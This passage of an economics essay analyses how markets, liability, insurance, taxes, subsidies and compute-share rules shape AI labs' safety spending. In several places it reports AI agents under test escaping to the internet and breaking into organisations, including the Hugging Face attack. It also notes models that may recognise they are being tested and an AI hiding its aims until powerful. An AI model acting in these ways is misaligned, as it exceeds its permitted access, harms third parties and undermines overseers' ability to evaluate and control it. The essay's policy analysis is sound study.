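| Similarity of the clients' products (0 to 1) | Safety data, compared with the level that maximises industry profit | Compared with the level that maximises market welfare |
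|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% more | 13% less |
| 0.5 | 53% more | 3% less |
| 0.8 | 91% more | 9% more |

Market welfare is the industry's profit plus what consumers gain from their purchases, excluding any harm consumers suffer from accidents. Including that harm can raise or lower the best level of safety. The best level can fall because making chatbots safer also makes them cheaper, so people use them more and have more of the accidents that training can't prevent.

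More competition doesn't always increase safety. Each additional client leaves the others with less profit to protect, so they lower their safety target. Safety rises with the number of clients only once there are enough of them that the provider finds it worthwhile to exceed the target.

The provider's training helps every client, but the provider pays for it before negotiating fees, and the clients keep part of the gain. In the earlier example, Lab A could charge the 50 companies the full $10 million they saved. If it could charge only half, it would earn $5 million from training that cost $6 million, so it wouldn't do the training. The companies would be better off splitting the cost, but each negotiates alone and has no reason to pay on behalf of the other 49.

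A provider that charges a flat subscription, gets half of each client's gain and has a ρ of ½ does only a quarter as much safety training as would be best for the industry. It would do even less if it charged by use.

Clients make up the shortfall with their own training, which wastes money because each client repeats work that the provider could have done once. The products are less safe only if the provider's best level of training would have taken total training above the clients' target.

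Tsoy also considers a market with several providers. In this model, if clients can switch providers at a cost, their fees fall but the level of safety stays the same. The threat to leave changes how clients and providers divide the gain from using AI, but not how much another dollar of safety training is worth.

In the model, a minimum safety level for the clients' products raises safety only if it is higher than the level they already meet. A minimum for the provider never lowers total safety, though clients may cut their own training in response. Very strict rules can drive clients to give up AI or the provider to leave the market. Fines and subsidies can also raise safety, but fines reduce profits and subsidies cost public money. If a regulator moves part of the clients' existing liability to the provider, the provider charges the clients higher fees and nothing else changes.

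### Why rivalry helps here and hurts in a race

In the race models, labs cut safety to win a prize for speed, but Tsoy's model has no such prize. In Tsoy's model, more safety training reduces a client's costs without making the AI less useful, so a client that neglects it falls behind its competitors. Those competitors are travel agencies, whereas the race models describe competition between the labs that supply such companies.

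Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophes and considers only ordinary errors, such as offensive or unqualified answers, which become rarer as training data grow. Both results could therefore hold for the same lab. It might train its model thoroughly to get refund policies right, because clients pay for that, but cut short its tests for loss of control because testing delays the next release.

### Three harms

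The market argument works much better for some harms than for others:

| | A chatbot misstates a refund policy | A model helps a stranger attack a third party | A lab loses control of a system, harming everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the buyer bear the harm? | Mostly | No, the victim does | Only a tiny share |
| Can the buyer see the defect? | Yes, from complaints | Yes, but the attacker wants it | Probably not in time |
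| Can the buyer switch? | Yes, at some cost | Yes, to a less careful lab | Yes, but the danger remains |

The pressure on a lab is weakest when an error favours the company that bought its system, and this can happen even in the refund case. If a shop's chatbot wrongly promises refunds, the shop loses money or angers its customers. But if the chatbot wrongly refuses refunds worth $1 million a year and customers challenge only $300,000 of that, the shop keeps the other $700,000 and has little reason to pay Lab A for a more accurate chatbot.

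When someone uses a model to attack others, the customer is the attacker, not the victim. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group in September 2025 using its Claude Code tool against about 30 targets, with a few successful break-ins. The targets had no purchase they could withhold to demand more safeguards, and the group would have preferred fewer.

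Safeguards can also drive away honest customers. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack on its systems, the commercial models it first tried refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead used an open Chinese model, GLM 5.2, to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, according to SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*. A lab that made its safeguards more precise would win such customers back, so that part of its safety work could pay for itself.

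Potential victims pay for protection, but the money may go to the labs that created the danger. Newcomer's *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* predicts that cyber-defence will become a major business for OpenAI and Anthropic. These sales reward a lab for finding weaknesses in other companies' software, but give it no direct reason to stop its own models from exploiting them. More dangerous models could even increase demand for cyber-defence.

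If a lab lost control of its AI, its customers would be among the victims, but each would bear too little of the harm to pay for preventing it. Suppose Lab B has 10,000 clients that would each lose $1 billion in the catastrophe. After Lab B has spent $23 billion on safety, another $1 billion lowers the risk from 1 percent to about 0.9 percent. That reduction is worth about $950,000 to each client, or $9.5 billion to all of them. If they shared the cost, each would pay $100,000. But a client that pays nothing gets the same protection, and one that leaves Lab B still faces the danger.

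Even if the clients negotiated as one, the market's safety budget would be smaller than the planner's, because most people who would suffer are neither clients nor owners. The clients' $10 trillion loss and the owners' $1 trillion loss would justify spending about $47 billion, compared with the planner's $69 billion.

The defect would also be hard to see, and customers would have little chance of finding one that the lab itself had missed. According to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that its ability to assess a model's safety is significantly limited because the model may know it is being tested. In the final version, the company warns that a model may have abilities nobody discovers until after its release, as The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* points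 out.

Labs can also learn of a problem long before buyers do. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI staff noticed by 26 May that models under test had reached the open internet. OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack about eight weeks later, so anyone who signed a contract with the company in June did not know about the warning signs.

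### How buyers reacted in 2026

The available sales figures give no sign that customers abandoned OpenAI after the attack. In mid-August, The Business Times put OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $40 billion. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who said the company's revenue was approaching $70 billion a year (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). The two figures may not measure the same thing. OpenAI also began releasing a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so sales might have grown even faster without the attack.

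Anthropic's growth slowed in the same months. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter but rose only 47 percent in the third, to $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi says the company struggled relative to OpenAI because of unpopular models, customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data, and OpenAI's impressive new release. If he is right, buyers cared more about performance and their own data than about an attack on someone else.

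That still doesn't show that buyers ignore safety, because a customer who left OpenAI over the attack had no obviously safer lab to go to. Anthropic's and Google's models had broken into other organisations too.

Many buyers seem to have treated the attack as a problem with their own security. Startup founders told Newcomer in September that they were using the same labs' models to find holes in their software. Dozens of AI companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open defensive tools (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). Newcomer also cites data from the finance company Ramp showing that AI spending per employee dipped in August, but one summer month isn't enough to show a boycott.

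Companies' purchases are stronger evidence of their priorities than their statements to analysts. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* lists reliability and security among the concerns of companies choosing an AI supplier. Both mostly protect the buyer, so a company can care a great deal about them and still pay nothing to make an accident elsewhere less likely.

A few very large customers might have enough influence to demand more safety work. Two of them provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and had no long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Either could have threatened to leave unless Anthropic ran certain safety tests. But The New Republic says many people believe the two largest customers are now Microsoft and SpaceX, and SpaceX owns a rival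 lab, xAI.

Labs also suffer for one another's failures. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier lab could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring heavy regulation. If an accident at Lab A cost it and four rivals $2 billion each in lost sales, Lab A would bear only a fifth of the total loss. Its rivals would have good reason to want it to spend more on safety, but they couldn't make it do so.

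### What investors price in

Investors have reason to care even about accidents that a company survives. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects AI failures to hurt shareholders through lawsuits, tighter regulation, security costs, slower releases and lost trust among business customers.

Extinction is different from other risks because investors can't protect their money from it by avoiding Anthropic. thezvi remarks that if Anthropic's technology killed everyone, its shares and bonds would perform identically. No other investment would pay out either. The share price could therefore stay high even if every shareholder thought the risk was substantial.

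Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. But the finance professor Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly publish long lists of risks. The length therefore doesn't show that investors demanded more safety. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus for the public.

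In its draft, Anthropic said it believed that building safe systems was a shared responsibility and "that the market will reward it". But Wang and Soni report that the company also told investors that new models drive its usage and revenue, and that staying at the frontier involves constantly releasing them. Investors can reward both safety and frequent releases, but when a safety test delays a release, Anthropic has to choose between them.

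So far, investors haven't visibly punished weaker commitments. SaferAI, which grades how labs manage risk, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, according to itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Its revenue was growing so fast that even a real penalty for weaker safety would have been hard to see in the valuation.

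A promise of caution did not put investors off either. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in November, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (Hindustan Times) reports that Amodei promised that day to take as long as necessary to be confident that new models were safe, and said the company would not bend to business pressure. Investors may have doubted that caution would cost much. thezvi thought the prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

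Public shareholders have little direct power over Anthropic. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. This protects cautious managers from impatient investors, but it also prevents investors from forcing the company to spend more on safety.

Some large investors might want a lab to spend more on safety. Suppose an index fund holds $10 billion of Lab B's shares and $1 trillion of shares in other companies. A catastrophe that wiped out both would cost the fund about a hundred times its stake in Lab B, so it should want Lab B to spend far more on safety than an investor who owned nothing else would. Selling its Lab B shares would not protect the fund, because its other holdings would still be at risk.

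Anthropic's contracts put pressure on it from the other side. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which is roughly 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Only $69.8 billion of that falls due within 12 months, and the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before it sold shares to the public, so it can afford a delay now. But most of its computing costs are fixed, while its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, so long delays will become harder to afford as more of these commitments fall due.

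## Liability, insurance, taxes and subsidies

Customers and investors give a lab little reason to prevent harm to strangers. The law can give the lab a stronger reason and still let it choose its safety budget. Courts can make the lab pay for damage after an accident, and governments can tax the risk beforehand or subsidize part of its safety work. Fines under existing AI laws make carelessness more expensive, but lawmakers set the maximum in advance, so a fine may be far smaller than the damage.

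### Where liability works

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) compares making people pay for the accidents they cause with setting safety rules in advance. Shavell says the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether anyone is likely to sue them, and what each system costs to run.

If a company understands its own risks better than a regulator does, that is a reason to prefer liability to regulation, because the company can choose the precautions that suit it. Labs know their own models best, but liability gives a lab no reason to prevent an accident it hasn't thought of. Anthropic learned of Claude's three break-ins only when it reviewed old test runs.

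Whether a lab can pay for an accident depends on the size of the harm. Anthropic's $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before its listing would cover less than 7 percent of the damage from a $2 trillion accident. The company could also sell new shares, but they would be worth much less after such an accident.

Victims are less likely to sue a lab if they can't tell whose model harmed them, or if each loses too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Hugging Face is an AI company, yet a week passed before OpenAI took responsibility for the July attack on it. A small business might never find out whose model harmed it.

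Liability usually costs less to run than inspection, because courts act only after something goes wrong, while inspectors have to check everyone. The saving is large when there are millions of drivers to check, but small when there are only a handful of frontier labs.

Shavell concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, but that the law should directly restrict activities that create significant hazards to health or the environment. A frontier lab creates both kinds of risk, which is an argument for using both methods. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, also finds that combining them generally works better than using either alone, because regulators know too little to set exactly the right rules and liability is too weak when companies escape suit or can't pay.

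### A harm the lab would survive

Suppose Lab B's system could cause an accident that does $2 trillion of damage to other people but leaves the lab in business. The risk follows the same curve as before, starting at 10 percent. Without liability, an accident would cost Lab B only $100 billion in lost reputation. The first $1 billion of safety work would reduce its expected loss by slightly less than $1 billion, so it would spend nothing on safety.

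If Lab B were liable for everything up to its worth of $1 trillion, it would spend about $23 billion. If it could somehow pay for all the damage, it would spend about $30 billion:

s = 10 × ln(10% ÷ 0.5%) = 10 × ln(20) ≈ 30

| What an accident would cost Lab B | Safety budget | Risk | Expected damage to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion in reputation | $0 | 10% | $200 billion |
| An even chance of losing $100 billion or $1 trillion | $17 billion | 1.8% | $36 billion |
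| $1 trillion, all it is worth | $23 billion | 1% | $20 billion |
| $2 trillion, the full damage | $30 billion | 0.5% | $10 billion |

In this example, Lab B's inability to pay in full does little harm. Liability capped at the lab's worth prevents $180 billion of expected damage, and the $7 billion of safety work it leaves undone would prevent only another $10 billion. A smaller lab is more of a problem because, on the same curve, a lab worth $100 billion or less would spend nothing on safety, however much a court might order it to pay.

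Rivalry also weakens liability's effect on safety spending. If such spending also reduced Lab B's expected prize, as in the earlier race example, the lab would spend $7 billion if its liability were capped at its worth, and only $14 billion even if it were liable for the full $2 trillion.

The legal standard also affects the budget. Under strict liability, a lab pays for the damage however careful it was. Under a negligence standard, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care, so a court has to decide what a reasonable safety budget would have been. If Lab B knew that a court would accept $30 billion, it would spend that much. This is $7 billion more than it would otherwise spend, but it cuts the lab's own expected loss from $10 billion to $0.5 billion. Negligence can therefore produce the right budget even at a lab that can't pay for all the damage, provided the court knows what that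 budget is, which for now it could only guess.

Liability gives a lab no extra reason to spend on safety when the accident would destroy the lab anyway. In the original example, the catastrophe leaves nothing for a court to take, so Lab B spends $23 billion with or without liability.

### Making labs pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks liability can reach some of these catastrophes. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) argues that tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, directly addresses the main problem, that labs impose risks on others. He was responding to three writers who saw tort law mostly as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives.

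In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that ordinary damages fail in the worst cases. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He wants courts to add punitive damages when a lab causes a smaller accident of a related kind, so that the lab pays for the risk of a disaster before one happens.

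Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company and does $100 million of damage, and that one in every 10,000 such break-ins would cause a $100 trillion catastrophe. Each break-in then carries $10 billion of expected catastrophic harm, so a lab charged for that risk as well as the actual damage would pay $10.1 billion instead of $100 million. The Hugging Face attack looks like a candidate for such damages, since OpenAI could easily pay for the actual harm and agents that ignore their limits might do something much worse next time.

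Punitive damages are also limited by what a lab can pay. If near misses were only five times as common as catastrophes, each near miss would have to cost Lab B about $20 trillion, or 20 times its worth. If Lab B expected to lose its full worth of $1 trillion in either event, it would raise its safety budget from $23 billion to about $41 billion. It would reach the planner's $69 billion only if near misses were about a hundred times as common as catastrophes.

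A lab might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it could block its agents' access to other companies' networks but never find out why they had tried to break in. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and argues that punitive damages should depend heavily on how closely the two risks move together. Damages should be high if halving the number of break-ins would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and low if it would barely change that risk. A court would need evidence about this link, which is at least as hard to measure as Lab B's curve.

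Weil also concedes that his plan deters large accidents only when smaller, more likely ones are associated with them. An AI that hid its aims until it was powerful enough to act on them might cause no near misses. He describes another gap in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. If one lab's progress pushes its rivals to go faster and take less care, courts can't reasonably hold the first lab responsible for the accidents that follow.

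### Compulsory insurance

In a talk at Harvard College (2026), Weil proposed combining punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance requirements that would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurance can pay victims what the lab can't. It may also make the lab more careful, depending on how the insurer sets the premium.

In the example of the $2 trillion accident, suppose the law makes Lab B insure the $1 trillion that it couldn't pay itself. If the insurer can see Lab B's safety work and bases the premium on the risk, it would charge $10 billion at a risk of 1 percent and $5 billion at 0.5 percent. Lab B would then spend the full $30 billion on safety. If the insurer charges a fixed premium because it can't see the work, Lab B would spend $23 billion, as it would without insurance. If a fixed premium covered the whole $2 trillion, Lab B would spend nothing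 on safety because it would have only its reputation to lose.

Nobody sells $1 trillion of such insurance. In October 2025, Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. One person familiar with the matter said the true figure was much lower, and everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible claims. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits, which were then largely about copyright.

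Insurers have since tried to limit their exposure. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. *The coverage gap* reports that AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* reports that standard exclusions became available across the industry in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury caused by generative AI, according to Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

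More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report. Insurers with approval can still choose to cover AI, and in April the law firm Jones Day still thought that traditional policies covered many AI losses (*“A-Eye” On Coverage*, 2026). But by November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026).

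Cyber insurance has changed less. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), the law firm Stewarts' analysis of the Hugging Face attack, says that a victim's cyber policy may well pay for an attack by an AI agent, because such policies usually cover unauthorised access whoever is behind it. The developer's cyber policy may not cover its liability to the victim. If it doesn't, either the developer or the victim's insurer bears the cost, depending on whether anyone sues.

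The new exclusions mostly affect companies that use AI, and they could increase the pressure on labs. In the earlier chatbot example, 50 companies would pay Lab A up to $10 million a year for training that cost $6 million. If insurance covered two thirds of their losses and premiums didn't depend on the chatbot, the training would be worth only $3.3 million to them, so Lab A wouldn't do it. Without insurance, the companies again have reason to pay for the training. They may also use less AI, as CSIS fears.

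Insurers have made other industries safer. CSIS cites American fire codes, which came from a body that fire insurers founded in 1896, and the crash-test ratings that car insurers fund. Some insurers take a similar approach to AI. Beazley asks customers how they manage AI, and Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance. But specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

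Insurers struggle to sell larger cover because many companies use the same few models. *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims at once from the failure of a widely used model. CSIS also points out that insurers have little data on how often AI causes losses and can't check whether a customer's safeguards exist. It proposes a national database of AI incidents, licensed independent inspectors and eventually a federal backstop modelled on American nuclear law.

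Under that law, reactor owners buy private insurance and then share the cost of a larger accident at any of their plants. A similar pool would give labs a financial reason to care about each other's safety. A free government guarantee would compensate victims but leave Lab B's budget at $23 billion, because the lab still couldn't lose more than it is worth.

### When a lab disagrees about the risk

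Even a lab that can pay for an accident will spend too little if it thinks the accident is very unlikely. Suppose Lab B believes its risk without safety work is 1 percent, not 10 percent. Full liability for $2 trillion would then lead it to spend $7 billion instead of $30 billion. If it could pay no more than $1 trillion, it would spend nothing.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a developer that can release an AI system to everyone or test it on a limited number of users first. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator about the harm the system would do to people who don't use it. In this model, a tax equal to the damage done works like liability. It gives the right result if the developer and regulator agree about the risk, but an optimistic developer expects a small tax bill and releases too much.

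A tax charged in advance avoids part of this problem because the regulator bases it on its own estimate of the harm. But the developer's beliefs still affect its choices, because it may suffer some of the harm and because it values a test by what it expects to learn. To correct for both effects, the tax has to be higher for optimistic developers than for pessimistic ones. The regulator can't see what a developer really believes, however, and developers have an incentive to claim to be worried to get the lower rate.

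If all developers face the same tax rate, optimistic ones test on too many people and pessimistic ones on too few. The regulator does better by setting the number of test users directly, then approving or withdrawing the system after seeing the results. This works whatever the developer believes and, in the model, even if the developer can't pay more than it earns from sales.

An earlier version of the paper (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2023) found instead that neither approval nor liability was enough alone, but that compulsory testing combined with liability would work when tests are cheap. Both versions focus more on when to release a system than on how much to spend on making it safe. The 2026 version, a preprint, also includes only one developer, and every outcome is evaluated using the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator has misjudged the risk, it will impose limits based on that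 mistake.

### Choosing a price or a quantity

A government that can't observe a company's costs has to choose between setting a price, such as a tax on each unit of harm, and setting a quantity, such as a maximum amount. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares how steeply the cost of each further unit rises with how steeply its benefit falls. If the cost is steeper, a price is better. A quantity is better, as Guerreiro and colleagues summarise it, if the cost of each further unit stays nearly level, because a small mistake in the price then causes a large mistake in what companies do.

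Under the test, a price works better than a fixed limit for the risk of a $2 trillion accident. Every percentage point of risk adds the same $20 billion of expected damage, but removing a point gets more expensive as the risk falls. Suppose the government charges $20 billion per point and safety spending turns out to be half as effective as expected. Lab B would spend $46 billion and stop at a risk of 1 percent, which is the best level for society. A fixed limit of 0.5 percent would make it spend $60 billion, and the last $14 billion would prevent only $10 billion of expected damage.

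Delay is different because each extra week that Lab A waits costs it the same $20 million. A charge of $19 million for each week of testing it skips would not make it wait at all, while a charge of $21 million would make it wait until the tests are done. A government that wants six weeks of testing but doesn't know Lab A's costs exactly does better to require six weeks than to set a charge.

A limit on quantity is also better than a tax when the danger rises sharply at some point. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's models, there is no danger until technology gets ahead of safety knowledge. A tax set slightly too low could let labs pass that point, but a limit on capability would not. The case for a tax also depends on the government being able to measure the risk, which nobody can yet do well for a catastrophe.

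### Dearer and cheaper compute

Governments can measure compute more easily than risk, so they could tax or subsidise that instead. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model labs that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. A lab's share of total performance is its chance of winning the race. The model gives its safety as odds, so that odds of 9 to 1 mean a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster:

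performance = B × (performance compute)^β

odds of safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the lab is. α and β measure how quickly more compute improves safety and performance, respectively, and θ measures how much harder a stronger system is to make safe. When labs are identical, more expensive compute makes them safer only if θ is greater than α ÷ β.

Suppose cheaper compute lets a lab double both its safety compute and its performance compute, that α and β are both ½, and that the risk starts at 10 percent. If θ is 2, the risk rises to about 14 percent, because the difficulty of controlling the system grows faster than safety work improves, and a tax on compute would help. If θ is ½, the risk falls to about 8.5 percent, and a tax would do harm. Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier models, so a government can't use the model to decide which policy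 to choose.

The effect of subsidising one lab is just as uncertain. A large enough subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised lab can concentrate on safety. A smaller one may only intensify the race. Subsidising the most careful lab is reliably right only if that lab thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals do, and if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

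If the labs differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less careful one. Subsidising the careful lab pushes its rival to cut more corners on safety, whereas the careful lab cuts fewer when its rival gets ahead. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them. In their model, the labs choose only once and can't leave the race.

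These subsidies make all compute cheaper, and a lab can use the savings for capability research. The paper suggests studying discounts for labs that commit to a certain level of safety. Someone would need to verify the commitment.

### When outside money replaces a lab's own

A subsidy for safety work alone may only replace money the lab would have spent anyway, even though it seems more direct. In the earlier example of a catastrophe that would destroy Lab B, the lab spends $23 billion on safety. If a donor pays for $5 billion of the work on Lab B's list, another dollar of safety work is worth less to the lab, so it cuts its own spending to $18 billion. Total spending stays at $23 billion, and the donor has in effect given $5 billion to Lab B's owners.

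Paying a share of every safety dollar raises safety spending more than a fixed grant does. If the government paid half, Lab B would keep spending on safety until another $1 billion saved its owners only $500 million, and the total would rise to about $30 billion. The government would pay $15 billion of that, whereas a fixed grant of $15 billion would add nothing to the total.

The government would have to pay 99 percent of the cost to get Lab B to spend the planner's $69 billion on safety, because the lab's owners bear only 1 percent of the harm. A subsidy could work where liability can't, since the money arrives before the catastrophe. But a lab that pays only one cent of every safety dollar would want to label as much of its work as possible "safety".

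Some critics of safety funding argue that preventing small accidents also removes the warnings that lead companies and governments to act. They say that commercial interest in safety rose after the Hugging Face attack, and that a donor who had paid to prevent the attack would have prevented that response too. They conclude that until AI systems are capable of taking over, visible failures may do more good than additional routine safety work.

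This argument depends on governments and companies responding well to a warning, but many buyers responded to the July attack only by strengthening their own defences. Small accidents also have victims, and a failure that donors allow to happen may be larger than they expected. Even the critics grant that people who care about preventing catastrophe are useful inside labs, because others might improve only what is easy to measure.

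Outside money replaces the least of a lab's own safety spending when the lab would have spent nothing. If Lab B would lose only its reputation in the $2 trillion accident, it would have no safety budget to cut, and a donor's $5 billion would lower the risk from 10 to about 6 percent. Similarly, none of the five labs would pay alone for the $30 million method for detecting hidden reasoning described earlier, so a donor who funded it would add the full $30 million of research. Each lab could then, however, spend the $10 million it saved on building stronger models.

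## Requiring a minimum share for safety

Liability, taxes and subsidies change how much safety work costs or saves a lab, but the lab still decides how much to do. An input rule would set a minimum. In principle, lawmakers could require Lab B to spend the planner's $69 billion, but to set that figure they would need to know how quickly spending lowers the risk, and nobody does. The main proposals would instead require labs to devote at least a fixed share of their budget or compute to safety.

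If a lab had to devote a minimum share of its current compute to safety, the required amount would double whenever its compute doubled. OpenAI's 2023 pledge would not have grown this way, because it covered only chips the company had already secured.

### The proposals

Gan notes that in 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. They argued that safety research had fallen far behind capability research. A third of Lab A's $2 billion annual research budget would be about $670 million, and the lab now spends $250 million on safety. "Ethical use" also covers work that does little to prevent a catastrophe, such as making models fairer.

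The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes much further. It suggests that the US government require each lab to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. The customer minimum lets labs keep earning money while they slow down. Either minimum alone would slow the labs if the government set it high enough, and a customer minimum of 100 percent would stop capability research.

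The group is confident that strict limits make sense once AI can automate all of software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. Before then, the group would try out a minimum safety share of 5 to 20 percent.

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, asks for 25 percent of compute once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. The share would rise as models improved further. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model in ptd's account, scores 169. ptd admits that 25 percent is obviously not enough at such a late stage, but thinks labs might accept it and that it would set a precedent for stricter rules.

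The proposals would change Lab A's use of its 100,000 chips as follows, if a third of the research budget means a third of research compute:

| | Serving customers | Capability research | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A now | 50,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 |
| A third of research compute | 50,000 | 33,300 | 16,700 |
| 25% of all compute, taken from capability research | 50,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 25% of all compute, taken from customers | 30,000 | 45,000 | 25,000 |
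| AI Futures Project's two minimums | 70,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |

Lab A would have 25,000 safety chips in each of the last three rows, but its capability research could range from a ninth of its present size to its present size.

### The comparison with nuclear plants

ptd takes the 25 percent from nuclear plants, where, by ptd's reading, safety accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of building costs. The score of 205 comes from a comparison of disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, at $700 billion. A 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which ptd calls arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, cost $3 billion to $6 billion.

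ptd then assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index, because 5 points used to go with a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete. Going from 169 to 205 would multiply the danger by about 150:

2^(36/5) ≈ 147

An attack at that level would do roughly $440 billion to $880 billion of damage, which is about the scale of Chernobyl.

ptd concedes that the assumption is crude. If danger doubled every 10 points instead, models would have to reach about 242 before they matched Chernobyl. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model places AI that beats top human experts in nearly every field at 210, so the rule would start too late to affect how labs built it.

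Another weakness of the 25 percent minimum is that a lab would have to keep spending that share even if it no longer needed to. Regulators required nuclear companies to have containment buildings, backup cooling and other protections, rather than to spend a quarter of their money on safety. A company that found a cheaper way to meet the same standard could spend 15 percent and still comply.

Nuclear engineers also know roughly what a containment building will hold back, whereas a lab could use a quarter of its compute to study whether models hide their aims and learn very little. ptd takes a share of one-time building costs and applies it to compute, which a lab uses continuously. A share of compute also leaves out the lab's staff. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion article that favours learning from the nuclear industry, adds that nuclear materials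 are easier to count than algorithms. An inspector can weigh uranium but has to judge whether a computer job counts as safety research.

If anything, the analogy supports acting sooner than ptd suggests. A reactor has its safety systems before anyone switches it on, whereas ptd's rule would take effect only when a single AI attack could do as much damage as Chernobyl.

### What the law requires now

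No law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to set a minimum share. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. All three laws let companies decide how much money and compute to devote to meeting these requirements.

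The main proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, wouldn't change that. Two members of the House introduced it in July 2026. thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* describes it as essentially a federal version of the California and New York laws, and notes that it doesn't require labs to bring catastrophic risk below any particular level either. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, the act would require labs to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

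Fist and colleagues favour giving labs incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work, but only if automated AI research passes a danger threshold. They aren't certain that the benefits would outweigh the harm. They also point out that labs don't have to disclose most of what outsiders would want to know about how far they have automated their research. A government that wanted to set a minimum share would first have to require much better figures from labs.

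### Who gives up the compute

A safety minimum lets the lab choose where the extra chips come from. Lab A could take them from customers, who would get slower or more limited service, or from capability research, which would delay its next models. Gan compares these two sources in a model of one lab under a regulator.

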